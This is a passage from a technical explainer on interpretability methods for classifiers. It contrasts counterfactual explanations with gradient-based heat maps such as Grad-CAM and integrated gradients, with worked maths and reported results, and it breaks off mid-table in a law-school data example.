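# Counterfactual explanations compared with gradients when an input is far from the target class

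## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it differs from a gradient

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. A counterfactual explanation of its decision is a changed version of the picture that the same classifier assigns to a different class. The change shows what would have had to be different for the classifier to choose that class. A gradient-based explanation starts from a derivative, the rate at which the classifier's output would rise or fall if the picture changed very slightly, and includes no changed picture. Researchers use both methods to explain individual decisions.

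A photograph of a seabird shows why the difference matters. In an example from Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, a classifier labels the bird a Crested Auklet. A user might ask "why Crested Auklet?", or might ask "why Crested Auklet and not Red Faced Cormorant?" For "why Crested Auklet?", a standard method may produce a heat map that marks the bird's crown, its slender neck and its coloured beak. But the cormorant shares many of those parts, so the map is not much help with the question about the cormorant. The counterfactual singles out the beak: with a beak like the one in a certain cormorant photograph, the classifier would have output Red Faced Cormorant. (Goyal and colleagues get there by swapping regions between the two photographs.)

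The heat map in that example is a hypothetical description of what a standard method "may" mark, so the example illustrates a possible failure but doesn't measure one. According to the caption to the bird pictures, the new beak would make the classifier more confident in the cormorant. This is a weaker claim than the one in the text, because the classifier could become more confident without changing its decision.

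*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) describes the same weakness. It contrasts "why is this a truck?", to which wheels, hood and headlights are all good answers, with "why is it not a car?", to which the answer is the flatbed. Wang and Vasconcelos observe that when one object fills the picture, the heat map often covers the whole object, so maps for two similar classes mark much the same area. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a family of heat-map methods for the same reason.

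### Logits, boundaries and gradients

A network receives a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list x of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. From x it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over all classes.

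The comparison needs only two classes, the predicted class and the target class, which is the one the user asks about. Let S(x) and T(x) be their logits, and g(x) = T(x) − S(x) the gap between them. The sum in the softmax formula cancels in the ratio of the two probabilities, so the target class is e^(g(x)) times as probable as the predicted class. If the model predicts auklet, the target is cormorant, and the auklet's logit is 5 higher, then g(x) = −5 and auklet is about 148 times as probable. The decision boundary between the two classes is the set of inputs where g(x) = 0 and no third class scores higher.

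Chowdhury and colleagues write out the last step of a typical network. The earlier layers turn the picture x into a list of internal features, h. The last layer multiplies h by a set of weights for each class and adds a constant, so the gap is g = w·h + b, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights and b is the difference between their constants. The boundary is therefore flat in the space of features but not in the space of pixels, because h depends on x through many non-linear layers.

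The gradient of the gap, ∇g(x), lists the derivative of g with respect to every one of the 150,528 numbers. It supports a prediction about small changes δ:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

If the boundary is close enough that the linear approximation of g holds all the way to it, the gradient also roughly gives the counterfactual. Moving the image a distance of |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖ in the direction of ∇g(x) reaches g = 0, and no step of shorter Euclidean length does. The two kinds of explanation are therefore closely related for inputs near the boundary, and the interesting disagreements begin where the linear approximation fails.

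### Grad-CAM, and a "counterfactual" without a changed picture

Users usually see gradients as an attribution heat map, an image overlaid with scores for how important each pixel or region is to an output. The simplest version plots the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argue that these plots look nearly identical for different classes. Their method, which became one of the standard ones, takes the derivative at a deeper layer instead.

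It works like this. A convolutional network passes a picture through layers, and each layer produces a stack of small grids, the feature maps. A high value in a cell means that some learned pattern is present at that place. Grad-CAM takes the logit of a chosen class and computes its derivative with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. It averages the derivatives over each map, which gives one weight αₖ per map Aₖ. It then adds up the maps with those weights and sets all negative values to zero:

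heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

For the networks in the original experiments, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, enlarged to the size of the picture. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. This improves on pixel gradients, but it is an easier test than the auklet, where the evidence for both classes is on one bird. Another drawback is that clipping at zero removes any evidence against the chosen class from the map.

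Selvaraju and colleagues run Grad-CAM with the sign of every derivative reversed and call the output a "counterfactual explanation". The name is confusing because the procedure uses no counterfactual picture. Suppose that the network sees a bullmastiff and a cat and predicts bullmastiff. The reversed map for bullmastiff marks the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues take this to mean that removing the cat would make the network more confident of the dog. In *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) treat the same kind of map as the answer to "what if the bullmastiff was not in the image?" They take it to mean that, without the dog, the network would have based its decision on the cat. These are two different hypothetical situations. Both statements may well be true, but the procedure tests neither, since the network never receives a picture without the cat or one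 without the dog.

A question of the form "why this and not that?" can also be answered without changing the picture. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) answers it with a heat map, made by feeding Grad-CAM a gradient that reflects the difference between the predicted class and the other class. In AlRegib and Prabhushankar's example, a spoonbill's pink, round body is a good answer to "why spoonbill?" even though flamingos have one too. For "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", the contrastive map marks the neck, because it lacks the flamingo's S-shape. This map is better targeted than the ordinary one, but it shows only where the relevant part is, not what would have to be there instead. The viewer must already know what a flamingo's neck looks like, whereas a changed picture would show its curve.

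### The closest possible world

The idea of explaining a decision by a changed input came into machine learning largely through the legal question of what to tell people affected by automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. In the paper's general form, a counterfactual explanation lists the values that certain variables had and the values that would have changed the output, with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The gradient for the same applicant would be the rate at which the credit score changes per extra pound of income. That rate is correct at £30,000, but it doesn't tell the applicant whether £45,000 is enough.

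Wachter and colleagues describe the smallest sufficient change as the "closest possible world", a phrase that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In 1973 Lewis proposed an account of when "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, if A is possible, the sentence is true when some world with both A and C is closer (more similar overall) to the actual world than any world with A but without C. To judge the sentence about the loan, we consider worlds where the applicant earns £45,000 and as little else as possible is different, and ignore those where the bank has also gone bankrupt.

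For a classifier, possible worlds become possible inputs, and similarity becomes a distance between them. Lewis starts from a given A and asks whether C would follow, whereas here C is given (the classifier outputs the target class) and the task is to find the nearest A that brings it about. The result is much easier to check than most counterfactuals in philosophy, because one can run the classifier on the changed input. Wachter and colleagues place their procedure nearer to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who models a hypothetical change as a small, targeted edit to some variables, than to Lewis. They don't claim to know how variables such as income and career cause one another in the world.

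Lewis's problem of how to measure similarity between worlds also applies to pictures. Worlds can be similar in many respects, and Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, asks how much weight each respect should get and offers counterexamples to Lewis's answer. The question has no agreed solution. In the 224-by-224 picture, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all 150,528 numbers by 1/255 is a Euclidean distance of about 1.5, and turning one pixel from black to white is a distance of about 1.7. The two changes are almost the same size by that measure, but the first changes 50,176 times as many pixels. Every claim that a counterfactual is the closest one therefore depends on how distance is measured.

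### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Recent work has settled on a few requirements for counterfactual explanations. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lists validity, proximity and plausibility. Validity means that the model assigns the changed picture to the target class. Proximity means that the changed picture is close to the original under a stated distance measure. Plausibility means that the changed picture resembles pictures that could occur in the world. In technical terms, it lies on or near the data manifold, the small part of the space of all possible inputs that contains real data. Most of that space is noise, since almost every random list of 150,528 numbers looks like television static when displayed as a picture. A picture can be valid and close to the original but still implausible. The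 standard example is an adversarial perturbation, a change too slight to see that alters the predicted class but not what the picture shows.

Chowdhury and colleagues add sparsity, meaning that few features change, and diversity, meaning that a user can get several different counterfactuals for one picture. They also add faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually arrives at its output, and "plausible" to the extent that people find it convincing. In work on counterfactual images, "plausible" instead describes how realistic a picture is. A realistic counterfactual may be unfaithful, for instance if a separate image generator added details that did not affect the classifier's output.

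Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. Definitions of faithfulness vary in where an explanation must match the model. Selvaraju and colleagues require it to be accurate near the input, while Chowdhury and colleagues require a counterfactual to correspond to the features and class boundaries that the classifier has learned, which may be far from the input. A gradient gives the exact slope at x, and a valid counterfactual correctly gives the class of one other input, so the dispute over which is more faithful is about how much more a user may infer from them. Evaluation has been slow to reflect these definitions. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) finds that evaluations of counterfactual images have mostly measured how small the change is and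 how good the picture looks.

### Three meanings of "far from the target class"

A picture can be far from the target class in three senses. The classifier may give that class almost no probability, the decision boundary may be so far away in input space that no small change to the picture reaches it, or the two classes may look very different to a person, as a dog and an airliner do. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

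A very low probability for the target class may reflect only the scale of the logits, not the input's distance from the decision boundary. If a classifier with two classes gives a picture a gap g of −5, the target class has a probability of 0.67%. Doubling every logit changes the gap to −10 and lowers that probability to 0.0045%, but the boundary doesn't move, so the picture is as near to it as before.

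Selvaraju and colleagues report a case in a real network, VGG-16, where the three meanings of "far" conflict. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the network gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" 0.1. They then altered the photograph imperceptibly so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. "Boxer" fell to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and "tiger cat" to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which puts their logits about 46 and 37 below that of "airliner". Judged by probability, the altered picture is extremely far from "boxer", but in input space it is very close to the original photograph, where "boxer" had 0.40. A person sees a dog and a cat in both pictures, although dogs and airliners look nothing alike.

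Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat in the altered photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, and for locating animals it is. The maps are less reassuring as an explanation of the network's decision, because the network had assigned both classes almost no probability and the maps don't show why.

Classes that look alike can also be far apart for a classifier. A child may well confuse a spoonbill with a flamingo, but a well-trained classifier can give "flamingo" a probability of almost zero for a picture of a spoonbill.

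The distance to the target class also depends on which inputs are allowed. When any pixel values are allowed, a tiny change to the photograph of the dog and the cat is enough for the model to classify it as "airliner", but among plausible pictures, the nearest airliner is a picture with an aeroplane in it, which is far from the original. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that, for images, it is at least as important for the solution to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the starting point.

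## What a local gradient misses when the target class is far away

A classifier that is confident in another class gives the target class a probability close to zero. The formula for that probability's gradient shows that the small value does little by itself to limit what the gradient can explain, and that the main problem arises deeper in the network.

### A small probability changes only the scale

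Write zₖ for the logit of class k and pₖ for its probability. For the target class t, the softmax formula is

p_t = e^(z_t) / Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Taking logarithms turns the quotient into a difference: log p_t = z_t − log Σₖ e^(zₖ). The derivative of the first term with respect to the pixels is ∇z_t. The derivative of the second is Σₖ e^(zₖ)∇zₖ divided by Σₖ e^(zₖ), which equals Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ. So

∇log p_t = ∇z_t − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ

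The derivative of log p_t is also ∇p_t divided by p_t, so multiplying both sides by p_t gives the gradient of the probability itself:

∇p_t = p_t (∇z_t − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ)

The bracket is the gradient of the target's logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, with each class weighted by its probability.

Suppose a network gives the seabird photograph a logit of 10 for auklet, 0 for cormorant and −2 for gull. The probabilities are then 0.99995, 0.000045 and 0.000006. Suppose also that brightening one pixel raises the auklet logit at a rate of 1 and the cormorant logit at a rate of 3, and has no effect on the gull logit. The probability-weighted average of the three rates is almost exactly 1, because auklet has nearly all the probability. If cormorant is the target class, log p_t therefore rises at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, while p_t rises at a rate of only 0.00009.

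The two rates differ by the factor p_t, which scales the derivative for every pixel equally, so it shortens the gradient without changing its direction. Heat maps usually show values relative to the largest derivative, so the maps of ∇p_t and ∇log p_t look the same. But a very small p_t can cause practical problems. In the altered photograph of the dog and the cat, "boxer" had a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰. Half-precision arithmetic would round that to zero and produce a blank map, and a counterfactual search that takes steps in proportion to ∇p_t would hardly move. Using log p_t or the logits avoids both problems.

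When auklet has nearly all the probability, the bracket is close to ∇z_t − ∇z_auklet, the gradient of the gap g between the two logits. The map for an unlikely target class therefore contrasts it with the predicted class, which is what the user wants. The map for the predicted class's probability is less helpful. The probabilities add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and the gradient of auklet's probability is minus the sum of the gradients of the cormorant and gull probabilities. Cormorant is about 7.4 times as probable as gull, so it has about 7.4 times the weight in that sum. A user who looks at the auklet map to find out why the bird isn't a gull mostly sees a contrast with cormorant.

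### Saturation

The network's output can also flatten around an input before the softmax has any effect, which is called saturation. For example, suppose a model with one feature has the output f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), and the input is x = 1. Moving x from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0. But the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so extending it back to x = 0 predicts a drop of 0.034, which is about 29 times too small.

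In practice, some features may saturate more than others, which changes their relative values in a heat map. Equal saturation would leave those relative values unchanged, as the factor p_t does. For example, if we add a second feature y to the model, so that the output is 1 − e^(−5x) + 0.1y, the derivatives at x = y = 1 are 0.034 for x and 0.1 for y. This makes y look three times as important as x, but setting y to zero lowers the output by only 0.1, while setting x to zero lowers it by 0.993.

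Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for this effect in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier with 1,000 classes. One of their photographs shows a camera, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large derivatives were to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blackened parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the classification evidently didn't depend on them. The gradient may still have been correct, because a very slight change to the background could have moved the output more than a very slight change to the camera. But blackening is a large change, and the gradient was a poor indicator of its effect.

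To measure how common saturation is, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random photographs and multiplied each one's pixel values by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black picture) to 1 (the original). They recorded the probability of the class that the network had predicted for the original. In all thirty cases the curve flattened as α rose, usually at around α = 0.2. The softmax can't be the whole explanation, because the curves also flattened for pictures whose final probability was well below 1, and so did the curves for the logits. Even in the middle layers, the activations (the numbers that a layer passes on) changed little as the picture approached full brightness.

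One hypothesis is that important features have large gradients early in training, but these gradients become small (saturate) once the network has learned the features well and the input lies far from the decision boundary. If so, saturation is worst for inputs whose target class is far away.

However, the experiment moves each picture towards black, not towards another class. A photograph of a camera at a fifth of its brightness still shows a camera, so a good classifier's output should be flat along most of that line. Flatness in one direction doesn't rule out a steep slope in another. For the camera picture, the average size of the pixel derivatives was also close to zero at full brightness, which suggests flatness in many directions. But those were derivatives of the probability, which are small whenever the classifier is confident. The measurements are good evidence that Inception saturates,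 but weaker evidence that saturation hides the features that separate one class from another.

### Curvature on the way to the boundary

A steep slope can also mislead if it changes before the boundary. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a score that depends on a single number, x. Suppose someone wants to lower the score to −10. The tangent at the starting point reaches −10 at x = −2.5, but the true score there is 91.5. A counterfactual search returns x = 2.15, where the true score is low enough.

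Fitting a straight line to a wider stretch of Wachter and colleagues' curve doesn't fix the tangent's problem. LIME, a popular explanation method, similarly fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs at many points around the input. Two of the wider fits are flat, which implies that the score is always 0. Another reaches a score of −10 near x = 0.9, where the curve actually has a local maximum. The fitted line may slope up or down depending on the range, so two explanations of the same input can imply opposite changes to it.

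Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to a driver asking which way is north. Pointing is enough for a short trip. On a longer one, a road that starts out northwards may double back or come to a dead end, and on a very long journey the driver may do best to ignore the compass and head for the motorway.

They call the two approaches "generally incomparable" and don't conclude that counterfactuals are better for every purpose, because someone who wants to know the slope at the input won't learn it from a counterfactual. They chose the curve to make a point, so it shows how badly a tangent can fail but not how often this happens in real classifiers. Many image classifiers have logits made up of flat pieces. The gradient is exact until the input crosses into the next piece, where it changes abruptly. How far it can be trusted depends on how many times it changes between the input and the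 boundary.

### What a gradient does guarantee

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) prove in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that, for differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs, no attribution is more faithful than the gradient within a small enough neighbourhood of the input. They start with the sign of each feature's score. An attribution is locally faithful in sign if, for every input, there is some distance ε within which raising a feature with a positive score raises the probability of the class, and raising a feature with a negative score lowers it. The gradient meets this condition because a derivative is the limit of the change in output divided by the change in the feature, so for small enough changes the ratio has the same sign as the derivative. No other attribution that meets the condition can have the opposite sign to the gradient.

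A second result concerns the size of the scores. Suppose we predict the output after a small step h by adding h·s to the current output, where s is the attribution. Potyka and colleagues require the error of this prediction to shrink faster than h, and only the gradient satisfies that. If two attributions both satisfied it, their predictions for a step of length h in one feature would differ by h times the difference between their scores. This is also the difference between their errors, which both become negligible compared with h as h shrinks, so the two scores must be equal.

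The gradient's sign is only guaranteed to be right within a distance ε of the input, and ε can be arbitrarily small. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects anomalies by applying the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to z = x². The probability of an anomaly is 0.56 at x = −0.5, falls to 0.50 at x = 0 and rises to 0.73 at x = 1. The gradient at x = −0.5 is negative, which is correct for small steps but wrong for a step to x = 1. A positive score would be wrong for a step to x = 0, so any method that gives x a single score has this problem, not just gradients.

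Monotonic classifiers are the exception. In these, raising a given feature can only push the class's score in one direction, and Potyka and colleagues prove that the sign of the gradient is therefore right at any distance. If a bank's model never lowers an applicant's score for extra income, a positive gradient at £30,000 correctly implies that an income of £45,000 won't lower the score, though it may not be enough to change the decision. Image classifiers are not monotonic, since brightening a pixel can raise a class's score in one picture and lower it in another.

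Potyka and colleagues also ran a test with logistic regression, a simple model whose weights show the true effect of each feature. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by weight on three datasets (diabetes, banknotes and breast cancer). Gradients had a correlation of 1.000 on all three, and LIME had at least 0.976. SHAP, a method that divides the output among the features according to a rule from game theory, had 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272. The perfect result for gradients was guaranteed, because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its weights. SHAP's low correlations don't necessarily show a fault, because SHAP measures how much a feature's value contributed compared with typical values. A feature with a large weight and an ordinary value should therefore get a low SHAP score.

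The theorems don't establish whether the pixels with the largest derivatives carry the evidence for a class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this on four image datasets. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the derivative, then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. If gradients pick out useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate. Results were mixed for ordinary networks, and in some cases the ranking failed badly. The ranking worked reasonably well for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations.

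With real photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels a network relies on. So Shah and colleagues made a dataset called BlockMNIST, in which every picture has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals that is the same for all classes. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient marks where digits appear in other pictures as well as where the digit is in this one. They also prove that it occurs in a simple network with one very wide hidden layer, on a simplified version of the data.

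This doesn't contradict Potyka and colleagues. The network has learned to detect digits in both places, so a small change in the empty block probably does affect the output, and the gradient correctly reflects that. The gradient is a poor way to identify which pixels led to the decision, though it may be better for finding where a change could alter it.

### Integrated gradients

To deal with saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues collect gradients where the network isn't yet flat. Their method, integrated gradients, has become one of the standard attribution methods. It starts from a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of evidence, which for Inception is a black picture. A series of pictures leads from the baseline to the query image x in small, equal steps. The method computes the gradient of the output F at each of them, multiplies every pixel's derivative by the amount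 that the pixel changes in one step, and adds up the results. With ever smaller steps, the score of pixel i becomes

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The pixel scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of the output's derivative with respect to each pixel times the rate at which that pixel changes. Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 shows that the total change in the output equals the sum of the scores.

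For the model with output 1 − e^(−5x) + 0.1y, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give 0.993 to x and 0.1 to y, which ranks them correctly. The number of steps matters because most of the change happens close to the baseline. If we take the gradient at the end of each step, ten steps give x a score of 0.766, and a hundred give 0.969.

For the photograph of the camera, the gradients at low brightness were much larger than those at full brightness and were concentrated on the camera. Sundararajan and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 150 random images. They blackened the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels, about a tenth of each picture, 100 at a time. The probability of the predicted class fell further when they ranked the pixels by integrated gradients than when they used the plain gradient. They caution that pictures with deleted pixels often look unnatural, which could affect the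 probability regardless of how important the pixels are.

The weak point is the baseline, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, as the answer to "compared to what?" They conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. A black baseline compares the query image with a black picture, although the user asked about another class. It also gives a score of zero to any pixel that is black in the query image, because that pixel doesn't change along the line from the baseline to the image. The score is zero even if the pixel belongs to the black coat of a Doberman and is the best evidence in the picture.

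We can use a photograph of a cormorant as the baseline and the gap g as the output. The scores then add up to g(x) − g(x′), which covers the whole change from one class to the other, including the crossing of the boundary. But the images in between show two birds superimposed, and the network has probably never seen anything like them. Changes along the path can also cancel out in the sum. In the anomaly detector, the probability is the same at x = −0.5 and at x = 0.5, so with one as the input and the other as the baseline, integrated gradients give the feature a score of zero, although the output dips in between. Potyka and colleagues similarly object that averaging gradients suggests a feature consistently moves the output in one direction when it may not.

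### A path towards another class

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, replace both the black baseline and the straight line with ones that depend on the network, the query image and another class. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference, a real image from a class other than the predicted one, and record its activations in the network's last hidden layer.
2. Compute which small change to the query image would bring its activations closest to those of the reference, and make that change.
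3. Repeat this from the new image many times and keep all the intermediate images. They form the path, and the last one serves as the baseline.
4. For every image on the path, take the gradient of the predicted class's output, multiply each pixel's derivative by the amount that the pixel changed in that step, and add up the results.

A pixel gets a high score only if it matters to the predicted class and must change for the image to resemble the reference. The final layer computes the logits from the last hidden layer alone, so if that layer's activations match the reference's closely enough, the network assigns the end of the path to the reference's class.

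Zhuo and Ge give an example in which the straight-line path used by integrated gradients fails. The output is the larger of x₁ and x₂ − 1, and the input is (3, 3), so the output is 3. Only x₁ has a nonzero derivative there. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3), x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. But lowering x₁ to 0 only brings the output down to 2, because x₂ − 1 is still 2. Both features have to fall for the output to reach 0. The path in IG² ends at (0, 1), where the output is 0, and both features get credit.

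Zhuo and Ge compared the methods on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. For the first measure in the table, people or a separate model outlined the region that matters for the label. The measure is the chance that a random pixel inside that region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so a random heat map would get 0.5. For the deletion measure, they removed pixels in order of their scores and averaged the probability of the predicted class, so lower is better. "Several real baselines" means integrated gradients that use real images from other classes as baselines but still follow straight lines.

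| Method | ImageNet, region | ImageNet, deletion | CelebA, region | CelebA, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.482 | 0.209 | 0.748 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.536 | 0.205 | 0.705 | 0.314 |
| Integrated gradients, several real baselines | 0.666 | 0.116 | 0.698 | 0.293 |
| IG² | 0.805 | 0.115 | 0.795 | 0.205 |

IG² is ahead in every column, but its largest lead on ImageNet is in agreement with outlines of the object. This measures whether the map looks right to people, but a network may well rely on the background. On the deletion measure, which does involve the network, real baselines and a straight line do just as well on ImageNet. For faces, the plain gradient beats integrated gradients with a black baseline on both measures, so saturation may not always be the main problem.

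The choice of baseline also seems to matter more than the shape of the path. On a set of silicon wafer defect maps, replacing the black baseline with the endpoint from IG² raised the region score from 0.732 to 0.845, even with a straight path. Adding the curved path raised it only to 0.849, but improved the result of another test, in which pixels reappear in order of their scores, from 0.842 to 0.898.

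Zhuo and Ge found that the heat map depends on the reference's class. References from classes the network considers likely gave narrow maps that left out parts of the object, while references from unrelated classes gave noisier maps that covered the whole object. This makes sense if the question is why the network chose one class over another, because a Doberman differs from a Rottweiler in a few places and from an airliner everywhere. By default, Zhuo and Ge average over references from many random classes, which blurs the contrast with any particular target class. A user asking about one target class would have to restrict the references to that class.

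As Zhuo and Ge acknowledge, the end of the path isn't a counterfactual explanation in the usual sense. Their search doesn't try to keep the change small, and on the wafer maps the difference between the original and the endpoint contained a lot of noise in irrelevant places. Multiplying this difference by the second gradient removed much of the noise. The user still gets a heat map rather than a changed picture.

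### Gradients collected during a counterfactual search

*GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) gives the user a set of counterfactuals and a score for each feature. The method is for tabular data, not images. It starts with several rows of random numbers and adjusts them step by step to reduce a weighted sum of penalties for poor validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity. At each step, it also records the gradient of the classifier's output at the current rows. A feature's score is the size of its average gradient over the whole search.

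To check the scores, Sanderson and colleagues prevented one feature at a time from changing and ran the search again. In a credit dataset, the feature with the highest score was whether the applicant had previously defaulted. When they fixed this feature, the average probability of the target class reached only 0.37, and the search found no counterfactual within the permitted number of steps. When they fixed debt, the feature with the lowest score, the probability reached 0.77, compared with 0.78 when every feature could change. In an obesity dataset, fixing weight lowered the probability from 0.76 to 0.18. In all three datasets, the feature with the highest score was also the one ranked highest by SHAP.

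The test shows that the scores predict which features the search needs. It is weaker evidence about the classifier's decision on the original input, because the same search produced both the scores and the test results. Another problem is that the search starts from random noise, so its gradients come from a path to the target class that may not pass anywhere near the original input. IG² starts at the query image, so its gradients more plausibly describe what lies between that image and the other class.

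Sanderson and colleagues also measured how the counterfactuals changed as the target class got further away. In the obesity data, the target was normal weight and the original classes ran up to the most severe level of obesity. For people one class above normal weight, the average change to a feature, on a standardised scale, was 0.21, and the distance to the nearest real cases was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the most severe class, the figures were 0.35 and 0.67. The larger change is unavoidable, since a heavier person has more weight to lose. The greater distance from real cases is more worrying, because it means the search returned less realistic counterfactuals for the inputs furthest from the target class.

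## Finding a counterfactual by optimisation

A counterfactual search changes the input step by step and gives the user the input at which it stops. Integrated gradients and IG² also follow a path through many inputs, but they produce a heat map. In the best-known version of counterfactual search, Wachter and colleagues express the search for the closest possible world as a minimisation problem.

### The objective

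During training, an optimiser adjusts a network's weights until the outputs match the labels. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Given an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, they look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises any gap between the output and the desired output, and d penalises distance from the original input. λ sets the weight of the gap. If x′ misses the desired output by any amount, raising λ makes the total grow without limit, so the maximisation over λ rules out every such x′. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′ with λ fixed, then raise λ and repeat until the output is close enough to the desired one.

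A model with two features shows why λ has to rise. Let f = 2a + b − 10 and let the input (a, b) be (1, 2), so the output is −6. The desired output is 0. If d is the squared Euclidean distance and λ = 1, the minimum is at (3, 3), where the output is still −1, because closing the remaining gap would increase d by more than it would reduce the penalty on the output. With λ = 10 the output is −0.12, and with λ = 100 it is −0.012. As λ increases, the solutions approach (3.4, 3.2), where the output is exactly 0.

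There is usually no formula for the minimum when the model is a neural network, so Wachter and colleagues search for it with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. They report that the choice of optimiser matters little. They are more concerned about local minima, which are lower than all nearby points but not the lowest overall, so they start several searches from random values of x′ and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

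### How the distance function chooses the features

In the two-feature model, moving from (1, 2) to (3.4, 3.2) changes the input by (2.4, 1.2), which is 1.2 times the gradient, (2, 1). So for a linear model and Euclidean distance, the counterfactual adds only the length of the step to what the gradient already gives.

Wachter and colleagues recommend a different distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

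This is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median distance between the feature's values in the data and their median. A few extreme values hardly affect it. Dividing by the MAD means that a change of a given size adds less to the total distance when the feature varies a lot from case to case.

Suppose a has a MAD of 1 and b has a MAD of 4, and the output must rise by 6. Changing a alone requires an increase of 3, which is 3/1 = 3 MADs. Changing b alone requires an increase of 6, which is 6/4 = 1.5 MADs. Any mixture totals between 1.5 and 3 MADs, so the best answer is (1, 8). It changes only b, the feature with the smaller gradient, whereas a heat map of the gradient would rank a first.

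The model's output is 0 at both (3.4, 3.2) and (1, 8), so both counterfactuals are correct. They differ because Euclidean distance counts a unit of a and a unit of b equally, while the weighted distance counts a unit of a four times as much. With a linear model, minimising the weighted L1 distance changes only the feature with the largest product of slope and MAD. This product is 2 × 1 = 2 for a and 1 × 4 = 4 for b, so only b changes. Rescaling the features by their MADs before taking the gradient would give the same ranking. In this example, then, the gradient and the counterfactual disagree only because of the units, and a fair comparison on real data would have to use the same scaling for both.

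The MAD is also zero for any feature where more than half of the data share one value, and the formula then divides by zero. In pictures of handwritten digits, this happens for pixels near the edge, which are almost always black. An implementation has to give such features some other scale, and that choice also affects which features change.

### Law students and diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on data about American law students. A small network predicted a student's average first-year grade from race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school and entrance exam score. They standardised the predicted grade so that 0 is the average, and asked what would have to change for the network to predict 0 for a student. The objective is the same as for a classifier, although the output here is a number.

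Each group of three numbers in the table gives GPA, exam score and race (0 for white, 1 for Black). "Plain L2" is the unweighted squared Euclidean distance.

| | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Student 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted grade | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.77 | −0.83 | −0.57 |
| Original | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 |
| Plain L2 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 |
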